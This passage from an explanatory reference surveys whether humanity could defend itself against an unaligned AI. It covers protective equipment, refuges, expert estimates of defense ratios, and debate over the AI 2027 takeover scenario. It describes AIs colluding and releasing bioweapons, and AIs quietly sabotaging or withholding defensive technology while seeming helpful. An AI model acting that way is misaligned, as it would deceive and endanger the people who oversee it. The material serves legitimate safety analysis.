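so the overall cut is only about fourfold. Measles would still have a reproduction number above 4. The table shows how the overall cut depends on coverage, both for Buterin's 18-fold reduction and for the 10,000-fold reduction that two good respirators might give.

| Share of contacts protected | Overall cut with 18-fold protection | Overall cut with 10,000-fold protection |
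|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 7 | 10 |
| 95% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 15 | 99 |
| 100% | 18 | 10,000 |

When 80% of people are protected, making the protection more than 500 times as strong hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining transmission happens among the unprotected fifth. Coverage of 80% is enough to stop a disease like early COVID-19, with a reproduction number of about 3. Stopping measles at its worst would require complete coverage with Buterin's measures, or about 95% coverage with respirators. Once protection is fairly strong, a defender gains more by protecting more people than by improving the equipment.

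### The last people reached

Designs, safety tests and sequencing software are shared costs, so they cost less per person as more people use them. Manufacturing also gets cheaper with volume. *The four pillars* notes that some overseas factories already claim to make elastomeric respirators for under $5.

Other costs rise as protection reaches people who are harder to serve. A Nigerian reader of *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* pointed out that even the cheaper lamp costs about nine times the country's monthly minimum wage. Kaufman replied that a filter would suit Nigeria better because it also removes dust and pollution, but the one he found still costs nearly twice that wage. He also thinks only about a tenth of the world's indoor space has air ducts, so most buildings have no existing system to fit with a better filter.

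Detection has the same problem. A scientist in Nigeria told Snyder-Beattie that many regions lack central sewers to sample and that sequencing supplies cost too much for his laboratory. Kaufman suggested nasal swabs, which need less sequencing. Some people can't wear an ordinary respirator for religious or medical reasons, and the powered kind costs $600 to $2,500.

The poorest people can't pay for their own protection, but an aligned side with most of the world's wealth could pay for them. Suppose a respirator costs $50 for most people and 100 times as much, including delivery, for the last 1%. Supplying that last 1% would roughly double the total, from $400 billion to $800 billion, or 0.7% of one year's world output. Time may be a bigger problem than money, since somebody has to reach remote villages and keep equipment working there.

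Some people will refuse protection however much the aligned side spends. If refusals leave one contact in ten unprotected, the overall reduction can't exceed tenfold.

### Food and water

Attacks on crops or soil could starve people who are never infected. The cheapest protection is stored grain. An adult needs about 220 kilograms a year to get enough calories, so a year's supply for eight billion people would be around 1.8 billion tonnes. At $300 a tonne, that would cost a little over $500 billion, or about 0.5% of world output. But it would take about 60% of a year's grain harvest, and people and animals already eat nearly all of each harvest, so building the stockpile would take years unless farmers grew much more or people ate less meat.

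Respirators, treated public buildings, a year's supply of grain and early detection would cost roughly 3% to 10% of one year's world output. Most of this is a one-time expense, although the filters, lamps and grain eventually need replacing. By comparison, the world spends 2.5% of its output on armed forces every year.

Growing food indoors is far more expensive. A person consumes food energy at a rate of about 100 watts. If an indoor farm converts 2% of its electricity into edible food, a reasonable guess for staple crops under lamps, each person needs about 5 kilowatts day and night. For eight billion people, that is more than ten times the electricity the world now generates. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power alone would cost $35 trillion a year, or 30% of world output. Sunlit greenhouses with filtered air would need much less power but far more land and glass.

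People would need indoor farms only if the land stayed dangerous, as it might with mirror bacteria.

### Sealed refuges

*Last Line of Defense* describes a shelter for a world contaminated with mirror bacteria, a plastic bubble with several high-grade air filters in a row. A fan keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, so air leaks out of any hole instead of in. The materials could cost less than $10,000 per person per year if manufacturers mass-produced the shelters.

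At $10,000 per person, protecting ten million people would cost $100 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. Protecting eight billion would cost $80 trillion a year, or nearly 70%. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that Japan was putting 76% of its output into the war by the end of the Second World War, so a society can spend that much briefly, but not indefinitely. Electricity for indoor farms would raise the total to about everything the world now produces.

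But if AI grew the world economy tenfold while shelter prices stayed the same, shelters for everyone would cost about 7% of output. Fast enough growth could therefore make them affordable, provided that people survived until then.

Cheaper shelters may be possible. *The four pillars* suggests that households could make high-grade filters from the fiberglass in their walls and use furnace fans to push air through them. Snyder-Beattie stresses that this works only in theory so far. It is more encouraging that laboratories keep mice without working immune systems alive behind plastic and air filters. He estimates that one of these mice costs about ten times as much as an ordinary one. Finland and Switzerland already have shelters for all their citizens that keep out biological and chemical agents, but these would hold only about 0.2% of the world's population, and only for as long as the food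 lasted.

Safe water is also difficult to find. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000* warns that water near rotting carcasses could contain 100 million bacteria per milliliter, so many that heating it might not be enough over long periods. It recommends drawing water from old aquifers, which surface water can take more than a century to reach in significant amounts.

People living permanently in the equivalent of a high-security laboratory would stay alive and awake, and could still tell their AI what they wanted. They would lose the outdoors and most travel. For a year or two, this would resemble a strict lockdown. If it lasted for generations, many people would say the aligned side had saved lives but lost much of what made them worth living. A refuge is much more worthwhile if the aligned side can use the time to defeat the attacker or make the land safe again.

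### Why concentrating people helps and hurts

Bringing people together makes protection cheaper per person. If a building doubles in length, width and height, it can hold eight times as many people but has only four times the outer wall, so each person's share of the wall falls by half. One team can also maintain the air filters for everyone inside, and one set of guards can watch the doors.

It also creates fewer, more valuable targets. Eight billion people could live in two billion homes of four or in 8,000 domes of a million. An attacker that could breach 1,000 sites would kill 4,000 people in the homes and a billion in the domes. To offer the same protection, each dome would have to take 250,000 times as many resources to breach as a home. That might be possible against germs, since a thick wall with excellent filters stops them reliably, but it seems much less likely against a large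 bomb.

Walls between people also stop a disease from spreading. Snyder-Beattie illustrated this for 80,000 Hours by imagining people in boxes. If an attacker and a defender can both release whatever they like into one person's box, the attacker probably wins. But if ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker can reach only the first, the defender can wall off the others. A dome loses some of this advantage unless it has sealed compartments.

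The best number of refuges depends on what counts as defeat. Suppose each refuge has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and everyone inside dies if it does. If all of humanity lived in one refuge, the chance of extinction would be 1% every year. With ten refuges that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in one year is practically zero, though they might fail together if they all used the same faulty filter. The expected number of deaths each year is 1% of the population in both cases, so dividing people up protects the species much more than it protects any one person.

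### Storing people

Christiano suggests putting some people into cold storage, which would concentrate them much further. Stored people wouldn't need clean air or farms. If each took up a cubic meter, all eight billion people would fit in a cube two kilometers on a side. The aligned side could bury them in many separate vaults, which would take far fewer resources to guard than cities.

Nobody can yet revive a frozen person, so there is no meaningful price for protecting people by freezing them. If revival became reliable, storage would firmly limit the cost of keeping people alive. But it would also interrupt everything they were living for, and they would have to trust their AI to wake them. Frozen people can't work out what they want or correct an AI that has misunderstood them, and Christiano's second reason for keeping humans alive was so that they could do these things. The aligned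 side could keep a few thousand people awake in refuges to supervise the AI, but then they would decide for everyone else.

### Uploading minds

Mind uploading would copy the information in a person's brain to a computer, which would then run the person's mind. Buterin imagines replacing the whole body with a humanoid robot and streaming backups to another robot on Mars. He warns that without uploading, a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, even with the other protective measures.

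If uploading worked, it would remove the asymmetry that makes humans a liability. Uploaded people couldn't catch a disease, and they could keep copies in many places, as an unaligned AI can. They would need electricity and computers, which the aligned AI has to defend anyway. Protecting them would become a computer security problem, where repairs are easy to copy. But an attacker that broke into those computers could alter people's minds as well as delete them.

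Whether uploading saves anyone is partly a philosophical question. Some people think a running copy with their memories would be them, and that losing the body would matter little. Others think the original person would die and a copy would take over, or that the copy might not be conscious. On either of these views, the aligned side would have given up the people it was supposed to protect. Engineering can't settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect the copy to say it felt fine.

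Uploaded people might also later lose what they valued. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin discussed the economist Robin Hanson's picture of a society of uploaded workers, in which those willing to copy themselves soon outnumber everyone else and competition leaves no time for leisure. Buterin feared that this competition could eventually favor less and less conscious minds. An aligned side under attack would face similar pressure to remove whatever didn't help it fight.

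Not everyone would agree to be uploaded or frozen. If 90% of people chose one or the other, 800 million would still need physical protection. Sealed shelters for them, at $10,000 per person a year, would cost $8 trillion annually, or about 7% of today's world output.

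## Expert estimates of how much defense an attack requires

The price of a respirator is easy to look up, but it doesn't show how hard an attacker would have to work to get around respirators, filters and everything else. That depends on the defense ratio in a war where one side is trying to kill people, and nobody has measured it. A few people have guessed, and others have answered surveys about which side AI helps more. (Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.)

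The most direct dispute about the number was in early 2025, between Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, and Ryan Greenblatt, who defended strategy-stealing for people who care mainly about the very long run.

### Barak's case that humanity can survive

The last thesis in Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. He starts with North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs and probably chemical and biological weapons. Two hundred years ago a country with that arsenal might have ruled the world, but North Korea today is poor and isolated. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals could destroy humanity if that were its goal.

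Barak then uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. Attackers use some of the world's computing, defenders use some, and the rest goes to ordinary business. He thinks the world is fairly orderly today because defenders have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Smarter AI makes each unit of computing more useful to both sides. It might help attackers more, in which case defenders would need a larger margin, but Barak says the extra advantage can't be infinite. Elsewhere in the essay he proposes always devoting a fixed, sufficiently high fraction of computing to safety, including dealing with unaligned AI, which assumes that the burden of defense is bounded.

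Barak also thinks the largest attacks are disproportionately hard, so that killing 1,000 people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing 1,000 in many small ones. And he doubts that a lack of intelligence holds attackers back. He suggests that if the planners of Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks had predicted the results better, they might not have attacked, because the attacks mostly didn't advance their goals.

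Finally, Barak rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some level of technology would devastate civilization by default. He expects that aligned AIs with most of the computing power would discover each dangerous technology first, giving people time to prepare. He also cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as evidence that governments can impose harsh measures quickly.

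The North Korean example only partly supports Barak's argument. North Korea produces well under 0.1% of the world's output and could still kill millions of people. Its neighbors are alive mainly because its leaders want to survive, not because anyone could stop every missile. So the example is good evidence for deterrence, but deterrence works poorly on an AI that expects its makers to shut it down anyway. The point about Pearl Harbor has a similar weakness, since an AI that predicted results well would pick attacks that did advance its goals.

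In the discussion that followed, Barak said he was imagining a very lopsided contest, more like the United States against North Korea than the United States against Russia. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, about 70 for each North Korean one. His claim is therefore about a world much like Christiano's, where the aligned side starts with nearly everything.

### Greenblatt's reply

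Greenblatt agreed that people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than they are, but he disputed how large the defenders' margin would have to be. His test case was mirror bacteria, which he guessed about 50 biology experts with ten years and substantial funding could in principle create if nobody intervened. He also guessed that a deliberate release would probably kill most of humanity. Another participant thought the project would be too hard and that people would eventually find countermeasures.

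Barak answered that the ratio of defenders to attackers is neither infinite nor constant. If 50 experts tried to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 tried to foresee and prepare for it, he thought humanity would have "a good shot". Greenblatt replied that keeping deaths below 30% in the mirror bacteria case might take more than 5,000 experts, partly because nobody has a clear plan for saving large plants. He said the ratio there could be well over 100. More generally, he thought the ratio for an attack that kills 90% of people is probably above 10, and plausibly much larger than 100 during some intermediate period of technological development.

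These positions are closer than they sound. Barak meant that 100 to 1 would probably be enough, not that defenders would need that much, and Greenblatt meant that it might not be enough. Both numbers are near 99, the highest ratio a side with 99% of the world's resources can sustain.

That limit assumes an attacker with 1% of everything, but 50 experts are far less than that. If the world has a million biologists, matching 50 attackers at 100 to 1 takes 5,000 of them, or half a percent. Matching 10,000 attackers, which is 1% of the total, would take a million, and only 990,000 would be left. So Barak and Greenblatt could agree on the ratio and still disagree about who wins, if they had attackers of different sizes in mind.

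Another participant pointed out that a finite ratio can still be out of reach. Deflecting an asteroid is possible in principle, but nobody in 1825 could have done it in a few years, however much they spent. This participant also worried that several dangerous technologies might arrive within a short period, and that people would have to survive every one of them.

For example, suppose there are five such technologies, each with a ratio of 30. An attacker with one unit of resources can put it into any of them, so the defender has to prepare for all five. The defender has 99 units, which is enough to defend against any one technology but less than the 150 needed for all five. The total falls only if some defenses work against several attacks at once, as air filters do.

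Greenblatt is more optimistic about the most advanced stages of technology, where he guesses that defense isn't at much of a disadvantage. But he thinks it might require drastic measures, such as moving everyone into sealed laboratories or uploading their minds. In a more extreme case, attackers might be able to destroy any fixed location, so survivors would have to keep moving quickly and unpredictably, perhaps accelerating hard enough to kill a human body. He notes that people could avoid all of this by not letting a rogue superintelligence exist for long.

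### How hard it is to kill the last few percent

Barak and Greenblatt also disagreed about how much harder it is for an attacker to kill a larger share of people. Barak thought killing 99% would be about ten times as hard as killing 90%, or perhaps more. Greenblatt thought it would be about twice as hard.

The gap between the two guesses matters because it compounds. The table extends both guesses by assuming that each further tenfold cut in the number of survivors multiplies the effort by the same factor. Neither person claimed this, and Greenblatt said he didn't expect such a regular pattern.

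| Share of people killed | Survivors | Effort, if each step is 10 times as hard | Effort, if each step is twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 80 million | 10 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 100 | 4 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | 10,000 | 16 |

An attacker that could just barely kill 90% of people would be nowhere near causing extinction if Barak is right, but fairly close if Greenblatt is right.

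The disagreement also affects which outcomes the aligned side can prevent. Suppose that side has 99% of the resources, or 99 units for each unit the attacker has. If preventing an attack from killing 90% of people takes 200 units of defense per unit of attack, the aligned side can't do it. Killing 99% takes the attacker more effort against the same defenses, so preventing that takes less defense per unit of attack. The ratio is 20 on Barak's guess, which the aligned side can meet, and 100 on Greenblatt's, which is just out of reach.

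Barak's evidence is that terrorists kill few people at a time. Greenblatt replied that terrorists may gain little from killing more, in which case the record reflects their goals and not how hard it is to kill more. This is a good objection, and the same problem makes death rates in past wars a poor guide to an attacker that wants everyone dead.

Given how contagion spreads, each of them may be right about part of the curve. A contagious disease can spread through a connected population without the attacker's help, so going from 50% to 90% might take very little extra effort. The last survivors would be people on remote islands, in submarines or in sealed shelters, and the attacker would have to reach each group separately. That part of the curve should be steep, as Barak expects, but nobody knows where it begins.

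Greenblatt doubts that the last few percent matter much to who wins, because an attacker might need to kill only 90% or less to take over. For example, he says an AI that controlled 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of its adversaries could then outgrow the rest of the world and would have a decent chance of destroying what remained.

The arithmetic is right, since opponents who began with 99.9 units would have about 0.05 left, against the attacker's 0.1. But the example assumes that resources disappear along with the people. A plague doesn't damage power stations or computers, and an aligned AI could keep running any that didn't need human workers. If only 1% of the defenders' resources kept working, they would have about 1 unit, ten times what the attacker had.

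Greenblatt's assumption is close to true today, because nearly all mines, power plants and chip factories need staff. But if those workers died, the attacker would lose most of its own supplies too. Robots would make both sides less dependent on people, though the aligned AI would still have to keep the attacker from seizing whatever the dead had left unguarded.

### The attacker with a quarter of a percent

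The commenter on Christiano's essay was even more pessimistic, giving a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources a high chance of victory. Everyone else would have 399 times the attacker's resources, so if they used all of them for defense and still lost, the defense ratio would have to be above 399.

But the commenter had in mind a surprise attack by a hidden group, so the defenders wouldn't be using everything they had. They might lose to an attack that they could have stopped with ten times the attackers' resources, because they hadn't committed any. The claim therefore implies a ratio of 399 only if the defenders are fully prepared. If they aren't, the claim is about secrecy, and better detection would help more than additional resources.

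A reader of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* raised a related worry that one malicious person seems able to kill more people as technology advances. Barak would presumably reply that defenders advance too. Those advances help only if people have put the new defenses in place by the time someone attacks.

### Why aligned AI might hold back

All of these ratios assume that the aligned side can use what it owns. Byrnes (2022) doubts this in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, according to an AI-generated abstract of the post. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) The abstract lists several reasons powerful, well-behaved AIs might fail to stop dangerous ones: attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust their own AIs enough to let them act, and defenders may lack resources. Defenders may also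 need to prevent dangerous AIs from existing.

On this account, better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society probably wouldn't be enough. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a huge defense system after an AI catastrophe, or relying on friendly AIs that are not "corrigible", meaning that people couldn't correct them or switch them off. According to the abstract, any of these is unlikely to happen, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI aggressively and partly because a small mistake could be disastrous.

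If people own 99 units of resources but trust their AI to use only a tenth of them for defense, the highest ratio of defensive to attacking resources that the AI can sustain falls from 99 to 9.9. Going by Greenblatt's guess for an attack that kills 90% of people, that is probably too low.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that the law limits what defensive AIs can do. An AI that acts for people or companies has to obey the law, since its owners would be liable if it didn't. A private security AI could guard its clients' computers but would have few options outside them. A police AI could act only after someone broke a law, and only on its own territory. A military AI could act abroad but would risk starting a war. An unaligned AI could meanwhile break into data centers and hire people with stolen money.

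According to the essay, lawful defenders have advantages of their own, including public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments can also change the law in an emergency, but they have to recognize the emergency first.

Barak's view of alignment makes these constraints tighter. He wants AIs to follow rules that humans write and to let humans decide when to break them. He explicitly accepts that this rules out an AI that would defy its chain of command for a higher moral purpose. This is sensible protection against an AI with bad judgment, but such an AI would also have to wait for permission to break a rule, while his estimate of humanity's chances depends on its being able to use its majority.

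Seth Herd, commenting on the same essay, recommended Byrnes's post for its treatment of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest risk. Herd thinks the usual defensive measures could work against AGI and provide months to years of extra safety, but would not work against an AI that invents and plans at a truly superhuman level. Otto Barten, who co-wrote the essay, replied in the same discussion that there is no consensus on whether offense or defense wins. He suggested that people might agree more if they first settled on a scenario, because they disagree about how powerful AI will become and what an attack would look like.

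### What surveys of experts have found

Several groups have asked experts whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) had AI and security experts rate AI's effect from 0 to 100, where 0 meant that only attackers would benefit, 50 meant that both would benefit equally, and 100 meant that only defenders would benefit.

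| Period | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 |
| Within 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Within 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 |

The standard deviations show how much the respondents disagreed. Even for the next two years, about 29% expected AI to favor defenders. The sample was also small. Of the 129 people who opened the survey, 34 finished, and no question got more than 46 answers. The researchers had emailed it to colleagues and asked them to pass it on.

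Respondents who expected attackers to have the advantage most often said that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to secure everything. They also said that defenders need more reliable tools and so adopt AI more slowly. Those who expected the gap to narrow mentioned defenders' larger budgets, better data and early access to new models. Potter and colleagues also worry that because AI systems search partly at random, attackers and defenders might find different flaws in the same program. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might instead lead both sides to the same flaws, and in their model less overlap is worse for the defender.

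A newer survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, also covers biology. Between April and July 2026, 111 national security experts answered it. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) gives the sizes of the specialist groups. Of 42 cybersecurity experts, 57% expected AI to shift the balance toward attackers in the near term, even though 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for defense. Of 25 experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, 13 (52%) thought AI favored offense in chemical and biological attacks, and only three were clearly optimistic about defense.

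The weapons experts disagreed about how much a design matters. Some thought AI-designed pathogens were alarming in themselves, and others said production and delivery were the real obstacle. Barak had similarly told Greenblatt that he wasn't sure intelligence was the bottleneck for either side.

Institutional reports mostly agree about the next few years of cybersecurity, but in 2025 experts disagreed about which side AI was already helping. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects near-term advances to help attackers more. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but warned that this might not last. However, the experts whom Potter and colleagues surveyed that year rated AI as more useful for attacking computer systems than for defending them, at 3.2 against 2.7 on a five-point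 scale.

None of these results can be converted into a defense ratio. A rating of 34 doesn't mean defenders must spend twice as much as attackers, because the question was about who benefits from AI, not who was ahead to begin with. If defense costs ten times as much as attack today and AI then helps both sides equally, the rating is 50 and defense still costs ten times as much.

### The experts' track record

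There has never been a war between AIs, so people who estimate the defense ratio in one have no track record to check. Barak said he was not a biology expert and found it hard to argue about such scenarios, and Greenblatt's field is AI safety. Their numbers are best read as explicit statements of their intuitions, which are useful but aren't measurements.

On a related subject, forecasters and biosecurity experts predicted about five times as much success among novices with AI help as Hong and colleagues found in their laboratory trial. That was a much narrower question than the outcome of a war.

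Cybersecurity forecasts are easier to check. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws, with no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones. This early result is more favorable to defenders than most respondents expected. But even simple forecasts can be hard to score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a recorded increase in attacks might reflect AI or just better detection.

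Opinions can also go out of date quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey closed in mid-July 2026, before several incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models during cybersecurity tests. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers.

### Experts, computing power and money

Barak measured in computing power in his essay and in number of experts in his reply to Greenblatt, while most of the costs of protection are in dollars. The defense ratio can be very different depending on the unit.

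If each expert costs $200,000 a year, Barak's 50 attackers cost $10 million and his 5,000 defenders cost $1 billion, a ratio of 100. If the defenders' plan is to give everyone a reusable respirator, at the $3 per person per year that the Federation of American Scientists estimates for workers, that adds $24 billion. The ratio of spending rises to 2,500, although the ratio of experts is still 100.

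If AI then makes expert work 100 times cheaper, the attackers' bill falls to $100,000. The defenders' bill falls only from $25 billion to about $24 billion, because respirators cost the same as before. The ratio of defense spending to attack spending rises to about 240,000, even though the defenders get the same protection for slightly less money and could still easily afford it.

The enormous ratio would become a real problem only if the attackers used their savings to keep creating threats that respirators don't stop.

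Converting computing power into experts is difficult too. Having 100 times as many chips might let the aligned side run 100 times as many AI biologists, but they wouldn't necessarily learn 100 times as much, since many would be repeating one another's work or waiting for the same experiments. If useful results grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, 100 times as many researchers would produce ten times the results. A defender who needed 100 times the attacker's results would then need 10,000 times as many researchers. If both sides turned chips into researchers at the same rate, a defender with 99% of the world's chips would have only 99 times as many as an attacker with the other 1%.

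## Scenarios of how the balance changes as AI grows more capable

Any estimate of the defense ratio applies to one level of technology, and AI is changing that level quickly. The order of the changes matters as much as their size, since a vaccine does little good if it arrives a year after the plague. Several groups have tried to work out a plausible order by writing scenarios, or step-by-step stories about the future.

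Scenarios are a poor way to predict particular events. A story with 20 steps that are each 90% likely has a 12% chance of coming true in full. (Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.) But scenarios are useful for checking whether a set of assumptions is consistent. If an AI in the story invents insect-sized drones, for example, readers can ask why nobody has used the same technology to stop them.

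The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go, and compares guessing the strategy of an AI smarter than people to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. The team still found it useful to write a concrete scenario, because doing so made them notice questions they had missed and lets critics point to the step where the story goes wrong.

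### The attack in AI 2027

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its AI research during 2027 and finds signs that its best model is unaligned. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The model then designs a successor that serves the model's goals, and this successor becomes a trusted adviser to the American government.

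In 2028, both countries let AI run special economic zones, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. China's leading AI is unaligned too. In 2029, the two AIs agree to merge their interests in a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will serve everyone.

In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, and then Consensus-1 triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

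*AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The attack comes two and a half years later, so being easy to kill isn't why they lose. Better masks might save many lives in 2030, but they wouldn't put people back in charge, because by then Consensus-1 runs the factories and the armies, and no powerful aligned AI exists to oppose it. Christiano imagined an aligned side with 99% of the world's resources, but in this scenario it has almost none.

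### Buterin's reply

In his July 2025 response, Vitalik Buterin accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but questions whether its ending is consistent. He says that in the story, the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet doctors in the same story can cure cancer and aging by 2029, and mind uploading is available by then. He argues that people with that technology should also be much harder to kill with a disease.

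The attack depends on nobody noticing the infections, which Buterin thinks is very doubtful if people are constantly sequencing the genetic material around them. He says sequencing would also catch a combination of germs and chemicals that are harmless separately. Cleaner air, quick isolation and stronger immune defenses would also slow the spread. By 2030, he suggests, people might wear devices that make and inject treatments for new infections.

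He also answers the objection that nobody could install all this in time. In the story, the strongest AI has covered huge areas of land with factories and solar panels by 2030, so he thinks the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. The comparison is a fair test of the story's consistency, since both projects need robots and materials. But the second-strongest AI would have to be aligned and have its own factories.

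Buterin doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Suppose an AI can keep 90% of what it wants by leaving people alone, and would get everything if an attack succeeded and nothing if it failed. It would gain from attacking only if its chance of success were above 90%. If people were about to restrict it and it expected to keep only 20%, a 21% chance would be enough. Imperfect defenses can therefore deter an AI much more easily when it expects to keep most of what it wants without attacking.

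Consensus-1 is comfortable enough to wait unusually long before attacking, because gaining more power makes success more certain. Against such an AI, partial defenses might only delay the attack, unless they improved faster than its power grew.

### Why mature software might favor defenders

Buterin's protective machines would run on software, so he also has to explain why an attacker couldn't switch them off. He cites a trend line showing fewer bugs per thousand lines of carefully secured code over time. This is fairly weak evidence because it comes from a survey he had an AI tool compile.

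Buterin's reasoning about incentives is more convincing. A superhuman bug finder will find many flaws for an attacker if only the attacker has it, but developers who also have one can run it on every program before release and fix what it finds. He expects bugs to survive mainly where it is hard to define what a program should do, or where security matters so little that developers would rather add features. He thinks neither exception covers the machines that keep people alive, since "an attacker must not take control" is a clear requirement. He wants similar checks on the manufacture of critical hardware.

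Buterin adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking thousands of times faster than people, couldn't write code without such flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than the story assumes. This is a good reply if each side has a superintelligence, but it is less relevant to 2026, when AI is finding flaws by the thousand and most open-source projects haven't fixed the ones reported to them. He is describing the later stage of offensive-then-defensive scaling, and people would have to survive the earlier stage first.

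### Three preconditions

Buterin says that his countermeasures could save more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them immediately.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to work on defense.

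He thinks the first could turn out well or badly. Some countries have national police forces and others have local ones, and governments could end up buying all their security systems from a single company. For the third, he wants each person to have an AI assistant that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. A persuader might be somewhat smarter than the assistant, but the person would no longer face it alone. Since equipping everyone would take a long time, he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers.

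All three conditions concern who controls the defenses. None of them holds by 2030 in the race ending of *AI 2027*, so that ending could happen even if air filters work.

### Who would build the defenses

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with a reply, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that aiming for a single dominant AI is dangerous, and suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in his scenario. He also accepts that an aligned superintelligence working with a rival company could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack quickly enough. But he doubts that such a rival would exist, because he expects the leading companies to absorb, join or crush their competitors in 2028, so that almost all new technology would come from unaligned AIs.

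A commenter called abramdemski objected to Buterin's countermeasures on the grounds that if AIs in a coalition supply all the defensive technology, they can fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Another commenter imagined filters that block every virus except the one the AI plans to use. abramdemski also thinks that having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods and data.

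Tom Davidson, who researches AI and economic growth, asked whether an AI could hold back this way without getting caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make a separate list. If the AI left out an excellent idea, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and developers could train it not to do so again.

Kokotajlo answered by comparing an AI to OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten reforms that would keep the company from gaining unaccountable power, and he thinks it might well be carrying out none of them. This doesn't persuade everyone that its intentions are bad, because people disagree about which reforms matter. An AI could similarly fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that OpenAI would respond to pressure from the government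 and most of civil society, and that a company has at least that much influence over its own AI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

Sabotage is a much greater risk for some defenses than for others. People designed reusable respirators long before AI could help, and a laboratory can test a filter against harmless particles of every size without trusting whoever made it. It is harder to check that a new vaccine has no hidden weakness or that a defensive drone will obey orders during a war. A defender who doubts its AI therefore has a reason to rely on simple equipment, even where a cleverer design might protect people better.

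### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind an unaligned superintelligence would lose, perhaps to an attack they hadn't considered. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects alignment work to delay a company by more than three months, so the aligned AI would probably fall behind. Davidson thinks a six-month delay is fine, because building physical infrastructure on a large scale takes years, and an AI takeover would too.

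Figures from *AI 2027* suggest that a six-month lead would matter much more in research than in manufacturing. By mid-2028 in the scenario, the leading AI has done a century of thinking in six months, but the robot economy would take about a year to double if it couldn't trade with the human economy. A defender six months behind could therefore be a century behind in research, while the leader would have only about 1.4 times as many factories if both sides had started with the same number.

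Davidson's argument works for an attack that needs a large robot army, since the defender could build almost as many robots. It doesn't work for a surprise attack that needs little manufacturing, such as one using a new kind of pathogen. It would also fail if the number of robot factories could double every month, because a six-month lead would then make the leader's industry 64 times as large as its rival's.

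Kokotajlo distinguished surviving a surprise attack from winning the war that follows. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in both the United States and China. Finnveden noted that Buterin's first condition is meant to prevent one AI from controlling such an army, and suggested that different companies' AIs could run different military units. Kokotajlo thought the United States could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the race with China.

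Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about the general approach to protecting people. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over any central system for hunting threats. Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is practical. But societies catch murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to kill, and he thinks the most powerful AIs have to be handled the same way.

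### Whether unaligned AIs would cooperate

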